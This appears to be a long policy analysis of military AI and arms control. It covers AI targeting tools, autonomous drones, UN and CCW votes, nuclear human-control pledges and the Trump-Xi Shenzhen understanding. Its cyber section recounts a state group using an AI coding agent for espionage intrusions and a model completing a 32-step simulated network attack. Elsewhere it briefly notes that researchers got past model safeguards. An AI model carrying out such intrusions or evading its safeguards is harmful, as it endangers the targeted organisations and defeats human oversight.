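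Other armies at war have adopted similar tools. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew the software was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that its Avengers software was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras. Neither claim comes with an independent check. But three armies with very different resources turned to the same kind of tool under pressure, which is better evidence of its value than any one army's statistics.

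### Cyber operations

Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Skilled operators are scarce, so a tool that does part of their work should be worth a lot. Officials had also previewed a new cyber strategy that stressed offensive operations and the adoption of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*). For defense, an Army task force has planned an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

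States have begun to use AI for attacks as well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty organisations. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. A spy agency can tolerate many failures if each attempt costs little. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) retell the episode in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, and disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that section.

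In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Dodge and Hochberg note that human reviewers had checked only about 198 of the reported flaws, so the full count is largely the company's own estimate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the same model that month. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No defenders responded to the attack, so the test does not show that the model could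 break into a well-guarded network.

Even with that limit, the results give a government strong reasons to want the capability. A model that can complete a long attack unaided lets an agency run more operations with the same staff, which is what Sutton's forces lack. It can also search a country's own networks for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. A state that gave up the capability would lose both benefits, and its defenders would know less about what a rival's model could do to them. Giving it up would therefore be especially risky if the rival did not do the same.

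The case also shows that official figures lag behind new capabilities. The Pentagon published its 2027 budget request in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for the request to reflect what the model could do. The record of use is also incomplete. The public usually learns of a cyber operation when someone detects it, so the known cases include too many failures and too few of the most successful operations.

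### Surveillance and what governments refuse to trade away

The sacrifices a government makes to keep a capability are some evidence of how much it values that capability. To avoid circular reasoning, these should be sacrifices made outside talks on a ban.

A 2026 contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is one example. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven, and the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its terms of service restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using it within six months.

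The Pentagon accepted real disruption. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that it had depended on one AI supplier and that putting other models on classified systems took a lot of work. But SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models for classified networks, which made losing Claude less disruptive. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon wanted to conduct mass surveillance, because it may have cared mainly about the principle that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces can do. A refusal of this kind shows that a government wants to keep an option open, but not how much it expects to use it.

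Purchases by Chinese local governments give clearer evidence about surveillance. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of political unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more saw less unrest later. This gain in domestic control, rather than military strength, would not appear in a defence budget, but a government that fears its own population may value it more than many weapons.

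### Expert judgement and influence operations

Influence operations use false accounts, invented articles or targeted messages to change what people in another country believe. Their sponsors hide them, so there are no reliable figures for spending. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five such campaigns, run from Russia, China and Iran and by an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences.

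This suggests a modest value so far, though the most effective campaigns may not have been discovered. Writing the text may never have been the hard part, since a campaign still has to get people to read it. Lower costs could make small campaigns worthwhile without making them more persuasive. A government deciding in 2026 whether to give up this use would have to guess at its value.

Experts can make such guesses about capabilities that have no budget or record of use, but their judgements soon become outdated. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) called military spending on AI "relatively modest to date" and expected its military use to remain limited and incremental in the near term. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in January 2021. Five years later, the Pentagon was requesting $58.5 billion for AI and command systems and had used AI to help select targets throughout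 a war. Anyone who had used the 2021 judgement to predict what states would give up would have underestimated how much states would lose by restraint.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Dodge and Hochberg think that a country will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, for both economic and military reasons. They may be right, but they say so in an article against arms control, and a high estimate of AI's value supports their case. Companies that sell military AI and officials who want money for it also have an interest in exaggerating its worth.

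### Economic value

Commercial revenue avoids some of these problems, because customers are spending their own money. Anthropic said its revenue run rate, which is a recent period's sales multiplied to cover a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April. These figures are unaudited, and they may overstate a full year's revenue if customers cancel or understate it if sales keep growing.

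Revenue doesn't include what users gain without paying. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them on its free version. Competition can also reduce what a model earns without making it less useful, and a cheap, capable model benefits its users even when its competitors' shareholders lose money. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download, reportedly after training it for under $6 million. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, because investors feared that AI would need fewer expensive chips.

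Investment announcements are a weaker guide. That same month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. By 2026, spending was lagging well behind the announcement.

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (2025) to measure how well AI models do professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or both were equally good.

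In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2. The scores show how quickly models improved at well-defined office tasks, but they do not estimate economic output, despite the test's name. A score of 70 per cent does not mean that a model can do 70 per cent of a job, because the test leaves out physical work, dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs doing. The work judged worse than the human's may also contain mistakes that someone must find and correct.

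These measures add up the gains from all uses of a model, so they don't show the economic loss a state would suffer from a particular ban, which might cover only one use. They do suggest that giving up general-purpose models altogether would be very expensive, and that the cost is rising.

### Coding skill and the bundling problem

Skill at writing software has several uses that are hard to separate. Programmers pay for it, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. AI companies also use coding agents to write the software for their own experiments, which can help them build the next model sooner. A model that understands code well can also find security flaws in it. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

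Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is worth 100 units to a state: 60 from commercial programming, 30 from faster AI research and 10 from hacking rivals' computers. If the state destroyed the model to give up hacking with it, it would lose all 100. If it kept the model and promised only not to hack with it, it would lose at most 10, or just 3 if human hackers could supply the other 7.

The narrow promise requires a state to give up much less, but a rival has less reason to trust it because the model would still be running. If the rival thought there was an even chance of cheating, it might offer only half as much in return. Destroying the model would be more convincing, but no state would sacrifice 100 in value to give up something worth 10.

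Removing a model's hacking skill would also make it worse at programming, because programmers need to find security flaws in order to repair them. The model would write less secure code and be worth less commercially. A workable rule would therefore have to forbid attacks on other people's systems rather than the ability to find flaws. The protocol on blinding lasers draws a similar line based on purpose, but inspectors can look for evidence of that purpose in a laser weapon's design, which they could not do with a model's general ability to find flaws.

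In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, apparently after researchers at Amazon had shown that users could get around the models' safeguards. It was unclear whether the instructions covered the models themselves or only their use. Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release, so customers who wanted them for ordinary programming also lost access for a time.

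## Why do major powers resist a binding ban on autonomous weapons?

More than 160 governments have voted for international rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding ones. They do so partly because greater autonomy is useful to an army at war.

### What autonomy adds

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and drones can also lose the signal when they drop behind trees or buildings just before striking. Many drones in the war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The pilot chooses a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone heading for it after the signal is lost.

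Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, a unit would need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The estimate is rough because nobody runs controlled trials at the front, but even half the gain would matter. Drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

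As an alternative to software, both armies counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen is just short of fully autonomous. A drone that found its own targets would be useful if jamming cut the pilot's signal long before it arrived. The war in Ukraine has shown the value of partial autonomy much more clearly than the value of the full autonomy that a ban would forbid.

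Machines can also react faster than people. A ship's crew that detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, has 50 seconds before it hits. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an order. Ukraine faces slower attackers in much larger numbers. Its air force counted more than 800 Russian attack drones and decoys in one night in September 2025, and Ukrainian engineers have built gun turrets that track such drones automatically. These cases explain why armies want automatic defences against missiles and drones, but they give less reason to automate weapons that hunt soldiers, who move far more slowly.

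Autonomy can also save labour. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit was using software from the company Swarmer to let small groups of drones coordinate attacks. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. Requiring a human to approve every strike would limit such savings. If 30 drones reached their targets together and one supervisor needed 20 seconds to check each strike, the last drone would wait 10 minutes.

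American plans suggest that the Pentagon expects these advantages to grow. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Congress still has to approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. The command would have some of the powers of an armed service, possibly including control over people, money and purchasing. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports Hegseth as saying that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that can adapt quickly, rather than for any one type of drone.

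The Pentagon's 2027 budget request also included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from well under $1 billion the year before. Nearly all of that depended on the $350 billion package that Congress had not yet passed. The money would pay for equipment with very different degrees of autonomy, so only part of it would go to weapons that choose their own targets.

### The votes in New York

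The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The full Assembly usually votes on the same text a few weeks later, but the resolutions are not binding.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 |
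| 5 November 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2023 resolution asked only for governments' views and a report from the secretary-general. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and the United States voted in favour. Russia said the text would undermine the expert group already discussing these weapons under the CCW.

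In 2024 the Assembly went a little further by arranging talks in New York open to every UN member, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The United States again voted in favour. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and India moved from opposing to abstaining. Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also abstained, though none had opposed or abstained in the committee vote the year before. All five have since left the Mine Ban Treaty or suspended their participation. These moves suggest countries near Russia have become warier of limits on weapons they might need.

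The American position changed in 2025, after Trump returned to office. That year's resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of a set of rules with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Israel voted against it. The stronger wording may have played a part, but the change of government is a better explanation. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that in December the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI, which was much milder and did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva.

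The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution calling for negotiations, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The article describes this as a General Assembly vote, but it took place in the First Committee, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in a statement that Anews quotes.

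Support has thus stayed at around 160 states while the resolutions have asked for more. But the number of supporters falls as the commitment becomes more specific:

- In October, 163 states voted for negotiations on an instrument, a term that covers both binding and non-binding texts.
- The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that favour a legally binding one, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.
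- By the group's count, more than 95 supported a treaty during the November conference in Geneva.
- At least 50 wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one, according to American public radio reports that appear in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

These counts cover different groups of states, because only 128 belong to the CCW. They may also reflect who spoke and when. Still, a government gives up little by voting in favor in New York, especially if it has no such weapons, so the 163 votes probably overstate how many states would accept real limits.

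### The text in Geneva

The CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 on elements that a set of rules might contain, but not on whether the rules would be binding. The treaty's parties then had to decide what to do with those elements at their five-yearly review conference.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

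The conference opened on 16 November and stalled at once because Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers such as the European Union and campaign groups. The news agency AFP reported that Russia objected to observers taking part in the debate, while the German agency DPA reported that Russia wanted them to speak only at the end of the session and that no other state supported this demand.

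The most detailed account of the closed-door drafting is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He describes how the text lost force as the week went on:

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
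| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused the last two substantive terms in the text, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames the United States for helping to weaken earlier drafts but attributes the final refusal to Russia alone.

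The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed part of this. He told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, but he did not name them. Several news organisations list the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but they do not report how Israel responded to the wording.

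Thöni and the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both judgements are defensible. At the previous review conference, in 2021, states agreed only to spend ten days of meetings considering proposals and elaborating "possible measures". In 2023 they asked the experts for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. But the talks have gone on since 2014 without producing a single rule. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and any state can still block that decision.

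### What the governments want

The United States prefers guidelines it can interpret for itself. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons. At the 2021 conference, American diplomats proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should be involved in major military operations, but even that does not rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets once an operation has begun.

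The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. Its dispute with Anthropic was partly about the company's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the best models were not yet reliable enough for this, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A US appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Anthropic's terms restricted only its own customers, and a government could reasonably reject such a limit but accept one that also bound its rivals. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how the United States would treat a mutual ban.

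Russia has voted against every UN resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023. It says discussions belong in the CCW, where it has a veto, and existing law is adequate. Campaigners suspect it tried to restrict observers in November to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

Israel moved from abstaining in 2023 to voting against in 2025 and 2026. According to Mother Jones, it used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Since the 1990s, Israeli companies have sold drones that seek out enemy radars by themselves. India helped to block negotiations in 2021 and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature. Its opposition has since softened. It voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024 and was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

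Ukraine has perhaps the strongest immediate reason to want these weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, said in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Yet Ukraine was not among the five opponents in October 2026. It depends on the goodwill of European governments that support a treaty, and because Russia opposes one, Ukraine has not had to block it itself.

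The treaty's supporters disagree about how fast to move, but most want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and weapons that target people. It would restrict the others, for example by confining them to military objects. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for similar bans. Supporters often point to the danger to civilians. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, though some of the drones had little or no autonomy.

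The ICRC's proposal would let armies keep many of the weapons they value. Phalanx and similar defences shoot at missiles rather than people, so they could remain in service under restrictions. A drone that finds tanks by itself might also be legal if its users could predict its behaviour. But an army could not use drones that search trenches for soldiers and attack them without a pilot's decision, and attacks on soldiers are a large part of the drone war in Ukraine. The ban on unpredictable weapons could also rule out more than it seems to, because a machine-learning system that recognises vehicles in one landscape may fail in another.

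Fear of cheating, as well as military value, could explain the resistance. A government might want a mutual ban but expect its rival to break it, since a software update could let a drone attack without its pilot's approval. In the accounts of the Geneva conference, however, neither Russia nor the United States offers to accept binding rules in exchange for inspections. Their objections to binding rules come before anyone has settled how to check compliance. That is more consistent with valuing the weapons highly than with fearing that rivals will cheat, although a government that thinks inspection is hopeless might see no point in discussing it.

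### China's definition

China has joined neither camp. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among the states calling for new law, but with the note "on use only". A ban limited to use would leave China free to develop and stockpile the weapons. It abstained at the UN in 2023 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

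Much of the ambiguity comes from how China defines the weapons it would ban. In a working paper for the CCW in 2022, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or the target.
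- It evolves, learning by itself and extending its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A weapon presumably has to have all five characteristics to meet the definition, since the first alone would make every rifle unacceptable. Read this way, the definition covers almost nothing that a competent army would buy. A weapon that no one can stop and that attacks regardless of the target might hit its own side, and a commander could not plan around a machine whose abilities kept changing. The law of war also already forbids indiscriminate weapons. This case is close to the no-conflict pattern, so a ban would have almost no depth.

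China counts an autonomous weapon as acceptable only if it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. This leaves a wide gap between its acceptable and unacceptable categories. Suppose a drone crosses the front line, loses its signal, and then finds and attacks an enemy vehicle without a pilot. It is lethal and autonomous, and nobody can call it back, so it is not clearly acceptable. But it is not unacceptable either, because it does not attack indiscriminately or rewrite its own abilities. Jamming makes such weapons attractive because they can attack without a signal.

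If China dropped the last two characteristics from its definition, the ban would start to restrict useful weapons, because it would cover lethal weapons that act alone and can't be recalled. Armies could comply by making a drone abandon its attack when it lost its signal, but an enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. China's narrow definition lets it support a ban without having to choose between giving up such weapons and making them vulnerable to jamming.

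### Two forecasts from 2015 and 2016

Human Rights Watch argued in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers could be a model for autonomous weapons. Public disgust and fear that the lasers would spread had led states to act early. Human Rights Watch accepted that the two technologies differed but thought the dangers of autonomous weapons made an early ban more urgent.

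That same month, Crootof replied that the lasers were a poor precedent because autonomous weapons were a much broader category, some were already in service, and they offered advantages that might be hard to get any other way.

Events so far support Crootof's view. States agreed on the laser protocol in under two years, but after twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons they have not started formal negotiations. They may also have missed the chance to act before the weapons are deployed. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official says that autonomous weapons "are no longer a hypothetical future threat" and cites growing reports of their use. But experts quoted by DPA said there was still no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. The disagreement depends partly on whether older systems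 such as Phalanx count as autonomous weapons.

The ban on blinding lasers may still be a useful precedent for a narrower rule. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people would likewise prohibit the technology for one purpose and allow it for others. But armies could use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers, whereas they have no equally good substitute for a drone that can find soldiers under heavy jamming.

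Watts forecast more generally in *Autonomous Weapons: Regulation Tolerant or Regulation Resistant?* (2016) that a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was unlikely. His six traits mostly support this forecast. The weapons seem likely to be effective, some armies already had them, and they use ordinary bullets and explosives, which cause wounds that field hospitals know how to treat. Their notoriety favours a ban, but ten years of campaigning have not overcome the other traits.

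His forecast has held for a decade, but someone who knew nothing about the weapons could have made the same prediction, because most proposed arms treaties fail and a body that works by consensus makes failure more likely. The list of states that oppose binding rules is better evidence for his reasoning. It includes the United States, Russia and Israel, which all have military reasons to want these weapons. Belarus and North Korea fit his reasoning less well. Neither is a leading developer and both may be voting with Russia, although North Korea boasted in November 2026 of a torpedo system that uses AI.

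Watts could still be wrong. Human Rights Watch has suggested since 2021 that states negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions, and Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. A majority there could open negotiations without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to sign any resulting treaty.

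## Which AI uses have states agreed to rule out?

The Geneva talks produced no rule on autonomous weapons, but governments promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches and major military operations, and they banned or condemned a few civilian uses of AI. The United States and China also discussed how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. The military promises are political statements that no court can enforce. The European Union (EU) has passed binding bans, but they don't apply to military or national-security uses.

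### Nuclear launch

A nuclear launch in response to a suspected attack takes several steps. Satellites and radars pick up signs of missiles, and analysts judge whether the signs are real. Officers brief the head of government, who decides how to respond. Communications systems carry any launch order to crews, who check that it is genuine and fire. AI could take over any of this work, and governments have made promises about different parts of it.

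| Date | Who agreed | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| 16 November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 | All nuclear "command, control and communications systems" | Non-binding resolution |

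The United States, Britain and France made their pledge at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises them, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They repeated it in *Explanation of vote* (2025), France's statement to the UN on behalf of all three, and called it a "long-standing commitment". They said the pledge described what they already did. There is no public record of any of them cancelling a programme because of it.

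The three governments' pledge covers more than the final decision to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, but his job was to inform the people who did. A state could replace an officer like him with software and still truthfully say that a human decides whether to launch. The pledge might rule that out, because it includes actions critical to "informing" the decision. But the governments have not said which actions are critical, or how much a human has to do to count as involved.

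China's commitment came later and was more limited. In May 2024, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention the warnings that lead to the decision or the systems that carry it out. It did not provide for inspections, and neither leader named a system his country would give up. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, including Russia, have now affirmed the principle of human control in some form.

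The European Leadership Network (2025) reports that all five are also considering AI for their nuclear operations, including functions that might directly or indirectly affect decisions. They want to replace ageing equipment and fear falling behind their rivals. A promise about the launch decision alone would allow most of this work to go ahead.

The Soviet Union probably came closest to automating a launch. In the 1980s it built a system called Perimeter in case an American attack killed its leaders. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter would check for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. It would then give a few officers in a bunker the power to order a launch, so the final decision still belonged to people. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and Russia has not announced its retirement since.

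### Why the three pledging states voted no

Mexico led the drafting of the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. States can choose whether to tell other governments how they are carrying this out, and can withhold anything that affects national security.

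These were mild requests. Mexico told the committee that its draft would create no new process and cost the UN nothing extra, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an effort to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

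The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against the resolution, and 44 states abstained. China, India and Pakistan were among those abstaining, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state therefore voted in favour. In a separate vote, eight states opposed the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

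The only reason the United States, Britain and France gave for their vote was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 pledge.

Their complaint has some basis. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for nuclear disarmament, such as checking that states have given up their weapons. It doesn't mention that AI might help officers recognise a false alarm. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

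A missing paragraph about benefits is still a weak reason for the three governments to reject a demand so close to their own promise, which the resolution even takes note of. The important difference between the promise and the demand may be their scope. The three governments promise human control of "critical" actions and decide for themselves which those are. The Assembly demanded control and oversight of the whole command system, including any warning or communications software that a government considers routine. Switzerland pointed out that the resolution doesn't explain what human control would mean for nuclear weapons, so the three governments would have been accepting an obligation that other states might later define.

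The United States also objected to UN rules on AI more generally. It opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This helps explain the American vote but not the British and French ones, because Britain and France did not vote against the companion resolution. All three were apparently willing to promise human control in their own words, but not to let a majority of non-nuclear states extend that promise.

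The vote is therefore a poor guide to what these governments think about automated launches. India abstained in 2025, but its representative, Manish Tewari, told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). At least six of the nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control, although the votes alone would suggest that none supported it.

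They have not turned these separate statements into a joint commitment. The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December, 75 states that have no nuclear launch systems and belong to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons met and called for full human control of nuclear arsenals. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

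### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi extended the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described their understanding on CNBC the next day. It did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

The exact promise is uncertain without a text, and Bessent described it in several ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

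These are very different commitments. If humans had to be involved in every military decision, the US Navy could not let its Phalanx guns fire automatically, and Bessent did not suggest that the Navy would switch them off. A rule that covered only the launch of major operations would have required a human to order the American campaign against Iran, but would have allowed software to choose every target after that.

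The word "major" excludes a single drone strike, an intrusion into a computer network and, perhaps, a skirmish at sea. Small incidents can still be dangerous. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. Neither side had launched a major operation, so if both aircraft had been autonomous, the same collision could have happened without either government breaking its promise.

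It is also unclear what a human must do to be "involved". An officer might examine the evidence for each attack or approve a long list in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans. He added that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to settle which decisions to reserve for humans.

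Bessent's remark that the promise had "nothing to do with competition" can mean two things. He may have meant that the two countries can cooperate against a shared danger while competing elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that in the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead over China and defended tighter limits on chip exports. Or he may have meant that the promise rules out nothing that either side wants to compete over. In that case the two countries give up almost nothing, because their political leaders already decide when to begin a major operation.

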